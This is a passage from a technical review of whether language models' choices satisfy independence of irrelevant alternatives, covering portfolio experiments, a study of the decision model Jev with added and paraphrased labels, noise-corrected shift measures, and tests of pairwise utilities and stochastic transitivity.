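| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.498 | 1.10 | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
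| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |

The two extreme models swap order when the effect is measured in points of return instead of by the index. Adding the dominated asset shifts Gemma 4's comparison of the other two assets by the equivalent of 1.8 points of return, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.1. Gemma 4 goes from last place to about third, and Llama from first to tenth. Llama scores well on the index largely because it chooses almost at random, so its log-odds change little.

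The reversal holds under the variations that Buchanan and Foster tried. With two other wordings of the prompt, the same arithmetic gives 1.6 and 1.3 points for Gemma 4, against roughly 10 and 11 for Llama. The reversal also holds with the scales they fitted to randomly drawn pairs. But the division assumes that a scale fitted to one set of pairs applies to the menus in the IIA test, which may be wrong. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) repeats the econometrician Nathaniel Wilcox's warning that logit scales are not comparable across contexts unless the analyst first normalises the utilities within each context.

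The same problem appears when the temperature changes. Doubling the temperature halves every log-odds, including D, and would raise Gemma 4's index from 0.12 to roughly 0.4 without changing any of the model's scores.

The shift in nats is more useful for judging how well utilities fitted to pairs predict choices from three assets, and by that measure the predictions for Gemma 4 are the worst. Dividing the shift by the scale makes more sense for measuring how much the third asset changes a model's valuation of the other two.

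### Whether the order is stable

The study's evidence for a stable order comes entirely from pairwise tests of monotonicity, transitivity and whether preferences change smoothly as an asset improves. These tests don't show whether the favourite stays the same when a third asset is added. The IIA index doesn't show this either, because a shift of a given size could strengthen, weaken or reverse a preference.

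A reversal is possible. For the example pair, Gemma 4's fitted utility is about 2.6 nats higher for the safer asset, which corresponds to choosing it 93% of the time. A shift of 2.7 nats towards the riskier asset would leave the two about level. If Gemma 4 instead chose the safer asset 99.9% of the time, the same shift would only lower that to 98.5%. A count of how often the favourite changes would therefore be useful, and *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* reports one for the decision model Jev.

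The monotonicity test is also easy because one asset pays more and varies less. The seven open-weight models favoured that asset by 6.1 nats on average. Their average preference was 4.2 nats when they had to trade return against risk, and 1.8 when the two assets had equal estimated utility. In a third of the pairs in the transitivity test, one asset also paid more and varied less. On the closer pairs, as mentioned in the previous section, the models often chose the same position in both orders, so a ranking from a single prompt can disappear when the assets swap places.

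Rewording the prompt is a harder test, because the risk penalty β determines which asset a model prefers when neither dominates. Gemma 4 passes, with β between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. Its fitted utility implies a 93%, 88% or 97% probability of choosing the safer asset in the example pair, depending on the wording. For Qwen 3 14B, β falls from 0.0033 to 0.0021 when the prompt asks the model to "select" a portfolio instead of choosing an option. The implied probability of taking the riskier asset rises from 46% to 68%, so the preferred asset changes even though the assets and menu length do not. Llama 3.1 8B's β varies even more, from 0.0091 to 0.00015, but its choices in this pair are close to even under every wording.

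So the reading holds when one asset is clearly better, and for some models it also holds when the choice is closer. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a small forum study, found a similar pattern with tasks. It fitted a Bradley–Terry model to pairwise choices by GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the rating of "Do nothing" fixed at zero. Each task's rating had the same sign across both models and across free and fixed answer formats, but the sizes of the ratings differed substantially. This was again a fairly easy test of order, because five of the twelve tasks were plainly harmful, such as making a lethal virus, and five were harmless, such as writing a short poem.

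"Unstable strength" could also mean two things. If a third asset halved every log-odds, the model would be choosing more randomly from longer menus, and the analyst could keep the utilities and adjust the scale. If it raised some log-odds and lowered others, no single change of scale would work. Plotting the three-asset log-odds against the two-asset ones would distinguish these cases, but an average of absolute shifts cannot.

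### Direction and sampling noise

The index does not depend on the sign of D, so a consistent shift towards one asset scores the same as equally large shifts in opposite directions. Two menus with shifts of +1.1 and −1.1 nats both score 0.5, although their average shift is zero. This may explain an apparent conflict with the hiring study, where candidates dominated by both others had little effect on GPT-4's choices. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged signed changes in one candidate's share, so changes in opposite directions could cancel. The two studies also used different models, tasks and measures, so their results may not conflict.

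Sampling noise also lowers the index. The researchers read the open-weight models' scores directly and got Gemini's first-token probabilities from its interface, but for the OpenAI and Anthropic models they had to count sampled answers, with 50 per prompt for the three-asset menus. Suppose a model satisfies IIA perfectly and is equally likely to choose either of the two original assets. If the pair and the longer menu were each sampled 50 times in each of two orders, chance differences alone would lower the model's average index to about 0.89. With true odds of 9 to 1, the average would be about 0.82.

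The problem is worst when a model's answers are nearly unanimous. Suppose that, in each order, a model picks the safer asset 50 times out of 50 from the pair, then 48 times out of 50 from the longer menu, with the other two answers going to the riskier asset. The log-odds for the pair are infinite unless the analyst adjusts the counts. The common remedy of adding half an answer to each count gives a shift of 1.65 nats and an index of 0.32. Two changed answers in each order can therefore produce a score close to GPT-4o's 0.301. Noise may account for a good part of the low scores of the four sampled models. Finding out how much would require repeated runs of identical prompts, which the Jev experiment includes. Noise cannot account for the overall range, since Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B are both open-weight models.

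For the sampled models, balancing the orders can also make position bias look like indifference. If a model answers A every time in both orders, the corrected log-odds are zero. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) makes this point about forced choices in general, where an even split may come from real indifference or from a model that always picks the same position. If a third asset breaks this habit, the index will change even though the model's preference between the two assets may have stayed the same.

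Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias and IIA failures go together. They offered the models two identical assets and scored the balance between labels A and B with the same kind of index. Gemma 4 scored 0.000 and had the lowest IIA index, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836 and had the highest. They describe the two scores as strongly correlated, but the correlation across all twelve models is only about 0.24, or 0.42 using ranks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite always favoured one label for identical assets and still had an IIA index of 0.802, while Gemma 2 9B was nearly balanced, at 0.797, and had an IIA index of 0.327. A large scale might also lower both scores, if it magnifies differences between labels as well as between assets.

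### A decoy that favours neither asset

The experiment does not test the attraction effect, which requires a decoy that is "asymmetrically, rather than uniformly, inferior" (*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, 2026). Here both original assets beat the third on return and on risk, so that comparison favors neither of them. The third asset may still be closer to one of them, or may widen the range of risk and so make a difference in risk look smaller, but the index is unsigned and cannot show whether choices shifted toward the nearer asset.

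The result is more striking as a test of IIA because the third asset is worse than both others, which makes it about as close to irrelevant as an experimenter can easily make it. The result provides little evidence about regularity, however, because Buchanan and Foster's index does not measure shares.

### Training a model to keep its odds

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function they chose. An earlier version of the training aimed mainly to match the log-odds that this function implies for pairs. With a risk penalty close to zero, the model fit the function almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9997, yet its IIA index was only 0.355. An analyst who saw only the pairs could not have detected this low index. Part of the drop from Llama's original index of 0.920 reflects the model's scale, which rose from 0.039 to 0.733. In points of return, the shift caused by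 the third asset fell from about 4.1 to 2.1.

They then enlarged the training data and added penalties for favouring a label and for changing the odds between the other two assets when a dominated one appears. The index rose to 0.948 on unseen menus, so training can reduce IIA failures of this kind. But the training and the test used the same kind of third asset, so the high score may not extend to menus where the third asset duplicates one of the other two or is dominated by only one of them.

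This part of the study is also close to a controlled experiment on scale, because Buchanan and Foster trained three models that were identical except for their target scales of 1, 2 and 4. The index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496 as the scale increased, which corresponds to shifts of roughly 0.10, 0.29 and 1.11 nats. If the larger scale had only multiplied the same change in utility, the index at a scale of 4 would have been about 0.80. Measured in points of return, the shift nearly tripled, from 0.10 at a scale of 1 to 0.28 at a scale of 4, so dividing by the scale removes only part of the difference between these models.

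## Added and duplicated options in a decision model

The third asset in the portfolio experiment was always worse than the other two, and sampling noise may explain some of the shifts it seemed to cause. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, an October 2026 preprint by Dushyant Rajput, Nirdesh Chauhan and Siddharth Kosaraju, tests five kinds of added option, including a near-duplicate, and subtracts the noise. All five shifted the odds between the two original options. The near-duplicate had close to the effect people expect in the red bus example.

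### The model and the task

Jev is a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Given a passage, a question and a list of options, it returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, claims on the company's behalf that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. An independent benchmark on 37 datasets, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), found the choice probabilities well calibrated. But calibration is an average over many questions, so it does not guarantee that the odds on any one question stay the same when the list of options changes.

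Rajput and colleagues asked Jev to choose the label that fitted each of 1,000 messages to a bank (BANKING77), 1,000 requests to a digital assistant (CLINC150) and 500 news stories (AG News), all from public test sets. For each text, they identified the right label's strongest rival, which was the wrong label Jev rated highest on the full list. They then measured the log-odds of the right label over the rival, first on a list of just these two and then on a list with a third option.

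IIA is better justified for choices between labels than for choices between coffee and tea. If the probabilities express beliefs about which label is right, ruling out one label should leave the odds between the others unchanged, by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Adding a label that plainly doesn't fit should also leave those odds unchanged. A duplicate is an exception because it is right whenever the original is right.

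The researchers fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before the main run, which took 299,463 calls and cost $6.79. To cancel position bias, they averaged the log-odds over both orders of the right label and the rival. They also put the third option in every position. The analysis of shifts covers the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, on which both labels had a probability of at least 5%. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and often returns zero, so they added 0.005 to each probability to keep the log-odds finite.

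### Subtracting the noise

Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. As in the portfolio study, this noise inflates any average of shifts that ignores their direction.

The study's solution uses squares. Let D be the true shift for one text, and let e₂ and e₃ be the random errors in the log-odds from the two-option and three-option lists. The observed shift is then D + e₃ − e₂. If the errors are independent and average zero, the square of the observed shift averages

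D² + variance of e₃ + variance of e₂.

To estimate the two variances, the researchers ran every list again. The true log-odds are the same in both runs, so the difference between the runs contains nothing but error. Call this difference n₃ for the three-option list and n₂ for the pair. Each is the difference of two independent errors, so its square averages twice the variance of one error. Half the sum of the two squares is therefore the amount to subtract:

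y = (observed shift)² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2.

The squared excess, y, equals D² on average. The square root of the mean of y over all the texts is the root-mean-square (RMS) shift, in nats.

Suppose the observed shift for one text is 0.5, and its repeats differ by 0.2 and 0.4. Then y is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. For another text, the observed shift is 0.1 and the repeats differ by 0.3 and 0.1, so y is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. A true squared shift cannot be negative, but the analyst has to keep this value, because dropping it would leave only the texts on which noise enlarged the shift. The average y is 0.055, which gives an RMS shift of 0.23 nats.

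On simulated data with no true shift, y averaged zero, but subtracting the absolute noise from the absolute shift gave too high a result. The method would also fail if Jev had changed during the run, so the researchers repeated the 15,000 two-option calls at the end and found an average change of only −0.001 nats.

An RMS figure gives extra weight to large shifts, so it is at least as large as the average absolute shift. This makes the results below only roughly comparable with those for the portfolio choices.

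### Five kinds of added option

The examples in the table are invented. In them, a customer writes that her new card still hasn't come. The right label is "card arrival" and its rival is "card delivery estimate". The RMS shifts are for the bank messages and the assistant requests. The last two columns pool these test sets and keep the sign, so positive numbers are shifts towards the right label.

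| Added option | Example | RMS shift | Average shift, option last | Average shift, option first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | Sports news | 0.20, 0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random label from the same set | Exchange rate | 0.20, 0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Similar to the right label | Card activation | 0.31, 0.26 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Similar to the rival | Card delivery fee | 0.32, 0.24 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
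| Paraphrase of the rival | Expected delivery date of card | 0.52, 0.43 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

All ten RMS shifts are statistically significant. The RMS noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, so the effect of an unrelated topic is only a little larger than the variation between identical calls. The effect of a paraphrase is up to three times as large.

The unrelated topic is still the most informative case, because Jev gave it at most 0.1% of the probability on average. The right label and the rival share 100% of the probability without the topic and about 99.9% with it. A shift of 0.2 nats turns an even split into 55% against 45%, so one of the two labels must have gained about five points, which violates regularity. Rajput and colleagues leave a direct test to future work, but these numbers imply that regularity fails on many texts, so a random utility model with fixed utilities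 cannot reproduce the result.

Rounding doesn't seem to explain the result. When the rival has only 5%, a change of one percentage point moves the log-odds by almost 0.2 nats, but the pattern was much the same on texts where the rival had at least 10% in the pair.

The researchers attribute the average shift of 0.10 nats from adding a label similar to the rival to a similarity effect. Part of the shift may come from having a third label on the list, since a random label also moved the odds by 0.03 nats in the same direction. That would leave about 0.07 nats for similarity to the rival. If similarity has this effect, adding a label similar to the right one should have hurt the right one, but the average shift was close to zero.

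An attraction effect would have moved the odds towards the rival when the added label resembled it, but the odds did not move that way. The test is weak, because a decoy must be worse than the rival but not worse than the right label, and labels have no attributes such as price or quality on which they could differ like this.

Position also matters. A label similar to the right one moved the odds 0.10 nats towards the right label when it came first on the list. A label similar to the rival moved the odds even further towards the right label from the same position, so the shift cannot be an attraction effect caused by resemblance.

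These shifts rarely changed Jev's answer. On the bank messages, adding a paraphrase changed the top choice in 15% of cases, and adding anything else changed it in 5 to 6%. A case counted if the answer changed in either of two orders. Repeating an identical call changed the answer in about 1% of cases. On the closely contested messages, the rates rose to 31% for a paraphrase and 14 to 16% for other additions. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% for the pair alone.

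The researchers also replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the original wording into a description. The shifts were at least as large as before, so the names alone do not cause them.

### The paraphrase as a red bus

The right label corresponds to the car, the rival to the blue bus, and a paraphrase of the rival to the red bus. The table shows the average probabilities for 547 contested texts, with the paraphrase last on the list.

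| | Right label | Rival | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair alone | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's rule, paraphrase as strong as the rival | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects, perfect duplicate | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The right label keeps nearly all its probability, as the car should. The two wordings of the wrong answer split their share unevenly, with the paraphrase getting only about a third. The paraphrase may be a weaker option, which would make Luce's prediction less extreme. But if its strength relative to the other wording is 12.4 to 23.6, as Jev's probabilities suggest, Luce's rule still predicts about 56% for the right label, well below Jev's 64%.

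The right label's log-odds rose by 0.365 nats against the rival alone and fell by 0.110 nats against the two wordings combined. Luce's rule with equal strengths predicts changes of 0 and −0.69 nats, and elimination by aspects predicts +0.69 and 0. Jev's result is far from each prediction on at least one measure, and the preregistered verdict was "intermediate".

Nested logit allows for such intermediate cases. Put the two wordings in one nest, and let s be the rival's share of that nest. The formulas for nested logit then give

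shift against the rival alone = −(1 − λ) log s,

shift against both wordings = λ log s.

From the table, s is 23.6/36.0, or about 0.66, and its logarithm is −0.42. With λ = 0.26, the predicted shifts are +0.31 and −0.11, close to the reported +0.365 and −0.110. One can match both exactly with λ = 0.23 and s = 0.62. The arithmetic is rough because the reported shifts are averages of log-odds, while s comes from average probabilities. (The preprint uses λ for something else, the fraction of the elimination-by-aspects prediction that Jev reached, which was 0.53.)

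This fit is hardly evidence that Jev works like a nested logit. The nested logit has two adjustable parameters, λ and the strength of the paraphrase, and was fitted to only two shifts, so it would have failed to fit only if λ had fallen outside its permitted range. It does fail on the unrelated topic, which should leave the odds between the other two labels unchanged if it is in its own nest, but changed them in Jev.

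The results also varied a good deal around the average. On a quarter of the texts, Jev rated the paraphrase above the original wording, so some paraphrases were probably better descriptions than others. Rajput and colleagues suggest varying how close the paraphrase is to the original, from an exact copy to a related idea, which would show how λ depends on similarity.

### Longer lists

In another experiment, the researchers lengthened the list to as many as 255 options, the most that Jev accepts, and kept the right label and the rival in the first two places. They measured the shifts on 283 contested texts and accuracy on all 1,000 texts in the experiment.

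| Options on the list | RMS shift, unrelated additions | RMS shift, related additions | Accuracy, unrelated | Accuracy, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The squared shift grew by about 0.13 each time the list doubled. A shift of 1 nat would lower a probability of 70% to 46% or raise it to 86%. A program that acts only when a probability exceeds a fixed threshold could therefore behave quite differently after someone adds labels, even if Jev's top answer seldom changes.

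Unrelated additions also shifted the odds away from the right label, by an average of 0.31 nats at 255 options, although they received only 6.8% of the probability in total. For the longest lists, the gap between related and unrelated additions may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers ran out of related labels and filled the rest of those lists with unrelated ones.

The shift depends only on the options within one question, and extra text in the request does not produce it by itself. When the researchers kept the two options and added up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same request, the right label's average probability changed by less than 0.0006. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, also found that asking ten related questions together changed Jev's answers no more than repeating a request did.

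Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev scores each option relative to the others on the list. That fits the evidence, but TypeSafe has not published the model's architecture. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the company describes a two-stage procedure for questions with many options: the model first scores the options separately, then makes an explicit choice. If Jev used this procedure here, it may have contributed to the shifts on the longest lists.

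### Separate scores and what they cost

Two smaller models served as comparisons. One, Kev-4B, scores each option without the others in its input and then rescales the scores to sum to 1, which is Luce's rule. The other, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is an ordinary language model without instruction tuning. The researchers listed all the options in its prompt and read off the probability of each option's name.

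| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen, all options in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift from one added option | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Paraphrase: shift against the rival alone | +0.005 | +0.37 | −0.01 |
| Paraphrase: shift against both wordings | −0.56 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on contested texts, 2 options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy, 255 options, unrelated additions | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |

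Kev-4B nearly satisfies IIA, so it has the red-bus problem. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the probability of the right one, almost as Luce's rule predicts. Kev-4B also lost the most accuracy on long lists. When a model scores options separately, an added label can change the answer only by scoring higher than the previous top label, and a list of 255 labels contains many that might.

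Qwen's prompt most resembles the usual way of asking a language model to choose, and its odds were the least stable. When the researchers added a paraphrase, its average shift against the rival was almost zero, so anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that IIA held. But the odds on individual texts moved by about 1 nat, in directions that cancelled out. However, a small untuned model that picks the right label from two only 55% of the time is a poor stand-in for current language models. The comparison also doesn't adjust for differences in scale between the three models, which changed the ranking in the portfolio study.

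Jev can also score options separately if a program asks one yes/no question for each label instead of asking which label applies. Questions in the same request do not affect each other, so the answer for one label should not depend on which others the program asks about. The researchers confirmed this, measuring an RMS shift below 0.02 nats for every kind of addition and for lists of up to 128 options.

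Taking the label with the highest yes-probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the same list. At 128 options, the accuracies were 69.3% and 84.9%, respectively. Ties explain little of the gap. A likely reason is that yes/no questions have Jev judge each label separately. "Card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" may both seem to fit a message about a missing card, and choosing the better one requires comparing them.

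Separate scoring also brings back the red-bus problem if a program rescales the answers to sum to 1. Suppose Jev gives the right label a yes-probability of 0.6 and the rival 0.3. Rescaling gives the right label 67%. Adding a paraphrase of the rival that also gets 0.3 lowers this to 50%, although the message hasn't changed.

Choice questions and yes/no questions seem to measure somewhat different things. Li and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each of three labels, exactly one of which had to be right, and the three yes-probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. They differed from the choice probabilities for the same labels by 0.09 on average, and rescaling did not remove the difference. Li and colleagues report that TypeSafe's own guidance treats a choice as relative to its options and a yes/no answer as absolute. The choice format is not better for every purpose, since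 *Typed Decision Models* mentions one application in which rescaled yes/no answers were much better calibrated than choice probabilities.

### Limits of the evidence

The results come from one preprint about one version of one commercial product, Jev 1.13.0. A later version, 1.14, exists, according to a conference page, AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). The authors work at AltSlate Labs, and none is among the three TypeSafe founders named in Kumari's *What is Jev?* (2026). The preprint has no statement about funding or competing interests, which leaves open whether the authors have a tie to the vendor.

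Outsiders have to request the preregistration, code and raw responses from the authors. The language model Claude helped with the design, code and drafting. A language model also drafted the paraphrases, and a separate Claude reviewer recomputed the main numbers. A human check of the paraphrases would be especially useful, because the red-bus result depends on how close they are to the original labels.

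Every question in the study also has a right answer, so the log-odds reflect Jev's confidence rather than a preference. Tasks closer to preference may behave differently. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. In the classic version of the problem, describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points, or roughly 2.5 nats, though Jev still nearly always chose the certain outcome. In a rewritten version, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points.

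They also asked Jev to choose between eliminating one risk and reducing total harm by more. Jev chose the larger reduction in 99.6% of responses when that option came second, but in only 65.6% when it came first. Order had little average effect on the bank messages and assistant requests. Imperatrice and colleagues did not test IIA in these two-option problems. Because wording and order had large effects, it is risky to assume that an added option would shift Jev's preferences by the same 0.2 to 0.5 nats.

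## Utilities fitted from pairwise choices

The experiments described so far varied the menu, but in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) always offered two options. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, and concluded that large models have coherent systems of values. Pairwise choices can show whether a model's preferences are cyclic, and can show that IIA must fail on longer menus, but they can't show that it holds there.

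### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, then swapped the order of the outcomes and ran it ten more times, which gave 20 answers per pair.

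The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm selects which ones to ask about. It starts with random pairs and fits a first set of utilities. After that, it mostly picks pairs of outcomes that have similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

The utility model is Thurstonian. Each outcome's utility is an independent draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², so

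P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, that falls to 69%. The Thurstonian model in the café example gave every drink the same amount of noise, whereas this one lets a model be decided about some outcomes and erratic about others.

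The estimated sizes of large utility gaps depend heavily on the formula. Twenty unanimous answers are compatible with any true probability above about 86%, so a large gap and an enormous one can produce the same answers. The estimate therefore has to come from chains of closer comparisons and from the assumed normal distribution.

Presenting each pair in both orders is meant to offset position bias. On close pairs, GPT-4o often picked A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret picking the same letter both times as expressing indifference, because averaging the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting other pairs. But an ordinary bias towards one letter could produce the same improvement, since it would determine the choice on close pairs, hardly affect pairs with a strong preference, and mostly cancel in the average.

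Averaging the answers can also make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 nat and favours the letter A by 3 nats. It picks x 98% of the time when x is A and 12% of the time when x is B, which averages to 55%. The portfolio study corrected the log-odds instead, which would recover the full 1 nat, or a 73% chance of picking x. If adding a third option changes the letter bias, the average will change even if the preference doesn't.

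### What held-out accuracy shows

Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities on pairs they had left out of the fit, counting a prediction as correct if the utilities favoured the outcome that the model chose more often. Accuracy rose with model size, and cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer. In the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each preference. A single ranking therefore summarises these models' choices well.

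This measure of accuracy ignores the strength of a preference. If the fit predicts that the model will choose an outcome 51% of the time and the model chooses it 99% of the time, the prediction still counts as correct. Accuracy also depends on how different the outcomes are, because very different outcomes are easier to rank. For example, one of the 500 is an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, which any sensible ranking will put below the kayak.

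The researchers also translated the prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini into six other languages, changed the punctuation and labels, and placed the question after unrelated software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. Every prompt still offered two outcomes, so neither these tests nor the test on left-out pairs shows whether the utilities predict choices among three or more. This matters because, in the portfolio study, Gemma 4 31B was almost perfectly consistent on pairs, but adding a worse asset changed its odds more than any other model's.

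One of their experiments comes closer to testing choice from a longer menu. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option more than 60% of the time, which is good evidence that the top of the ranking carries over to open-ended choices to some extent.

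The 60% result is weak evidence about the odds, because the researchers didn't compare it with the share that the utilities predict. Suppose nine of ten paintings are equally good. Luce's rule gives the favourite 23% of the choices if it is 1 nat better than the rest, and 69% if it is 3 nats better. So 60% could be far above the predicted share or somewhat below it.

### The same pairs with different menus

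Suppose a language model chooses outcome a over outcome b 60% of the time. Suppose it also chooses a 60% of the time over a clone of b, which says the same thing in other words, and splits evenly between b and the clone. All the choice models in the table fit these three pairs exactly, but their predictions differ when all three outcomes are offered together.

| Model | Share of a on the full menu |
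|---|---|
| Independent normal noise, nearly all of it in b and the clone | 36% |
| Luce's rule | 43% |
| Independent normal noise, equal variances | 44% |
| Independent normal noise, nearly all of it in a | 60% |
| Full substitution between b and the clone | 60% |

Under Luce's rule, a has strength 1.5 and the others have strength 1, so a's share is 1.5/3.5. Under full substitution, b and the clone split the 40% that b had alone, and a keeps 60%. Debreu's recordings give the same two numbers. With independent normal noise, a's share depends on how often b and the clone both beat it at once. If a's utility hardly varies, b and the clone beat it independently, so a wins with probability 0.6 × 0.6. If nearly all the variation is in a, they beat it on the same occasions, so adding the clone barely reduces a's share.

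The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted therefore doesn't satisfy IIA, and can violate it substantially. Its predictions for a longer menu depend on the variances as well as the means. With only three outcomes, the three pairwise probabilities can't determine the variances, because the model has four free parameters once its zero and scale are fixed. With 500 outcomes, comparisons with the other outcomes can supply the missing information.

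A researcher still can't tell from those comparisons whether the noise in b and the clone is correlated. As with two equally good buses, the correlation leaves every pairwise probability unchanged, however many outcomes the researcher adds. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the noise is independent, which, for a paraphrase, is the same assumption that fails in the red-bus problem.

Under regularity, a's share can't exceed 60% and the shares of b and the clone can't exceed 40% each, so a must get at least 20%. Any share from 20% to 60% is compatible with some random utility model that fits these pairs. If regularity fails, as it did when a decoy raised a job candidate's share, the pairs don't limit a's share at all.

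### What pairs can test

Pairwise choices can rule out choice models, because most of these models restrict how the probabilities for three pairs are related. Suppose a language model chooses a over b 60% of the time and b over c 70% of the time. The table shows how often it must then choose a over c under various conditions, with the strictest at the top.

| Condition | Probability of a over c | What implies it |
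|---|---|---|
| Product condition | Exactly 77.8% | The Bradley–Terry model |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% | Fixed utilities with independent, identically distributed noise |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60% | Normal noise, even with unequal variances |
| No cycle | At least 50% | Any model in which the outcome with the higher mean usually wins |
| Triangle condition | At least 30% | Every random utility model |

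Under the product condition, odds multiply, so odds of 1.5 and 2.33 give odds of 3.5, or a probability of 77.8%. Strong transitivity requires the probability of choosing a over c to be at least as high as the larger of the probabilities of choosing a over b and b over c. It holds if all the noise follows one distribution, because the choice probability then depends only on the gap in utility, and the gap between a and c is the sum of the two smaller gaps.

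Strong transitivity can fail when some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose three outcomes x, y and z have means of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 2 for x and 0.1 for y and z. The formula gives 52% for x over y, 76% for y over z, and 54% for x over z, but strong transitivity would require at least 76% for x over z. The model still ranks x above y above z, with no cycle. The failure occurs because x's utility varies so much that its higher mean barely raises its chance of being chosen, while y and z vary little enough for a gap of 0.1 to matter.

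Normal noise does guarantee moderate transitivity, which requires the probability of choosing x over z to be at least the smaller of the probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z. Each probability depends on the gap in mean utilities divided by the standard deviation of the difference in utilities. The gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, while its standard deviation is at most the sum of the other two standard deviations. The ratio for x and z is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. In the example, x is chosen over z 54% of the time, which is above the smaller of the other two probabilities, 52%.

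The triangle condition applies even to a chooser who draws a new ranking every time. A ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in the cycle a over b, b over c and c over a, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Cycles are possible within that limit, because a chooser who draws the rankings abc, bca and cab equally often has each preference in the cycle with a probability of two-thirds. But if each had a probability of 70%, no random utility model could produce those probabilities.

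These tests can show that IIA fails, but not that it holds. If IIA holds on the menu of three, the odds must multiply across the pairs, so a failure of the product condition means that IIA fails on that menu. The clone example satisfies the product condition exactly, yet a's share on the menu of three could be 43% or 60%.

### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested strong transitivity in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large survey of human judgments about such crashes. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair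 using four wordings and both orders.

They calculated each item's average win rate against the other 49, then estimated a curve in which the probability of choosing one item over another never falls as the gap between their win rates grows. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve to measure how far sampling noise alone makes choices fall short of strong transitivity. The actual shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. Because the curve's shape is otherwise unrestricted, the result is evidence against identically distributed noise in general, not only against the Bradley–Terry model. However, using win rates in place of utilities is an approximation, so very small excesses over the simulated shortfall should be interpreted with some caution.

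Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each wording and order, and the excess remained. It averaged between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points per triple on the Moral Machine task, depending on the model, but only 0.02 points on city populations for Qwen 3.6 35B.

Fixing the order doesn't remove position bias, however, and can itself produce violations. Suppose a model adds 1 nat to whichever item comes first, and x always comes before y, and y before z. If z is 1.5 nats better than x, and x is 0.5 nats better than y, the model picks z over x 62% of the time, x over y 82%, and z over y only 73%. Strong transitivity fails by 9 points even though the utilities never change. The main test is safer because it weights both orders equally, and a constant bias then doesn't violate strong transitivity.

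To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues propose that each model has several orderings and draws one of them for each comparison. With ordering k, the probability of choosing i over j is

α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(u(i,k) − u(j,k)))).

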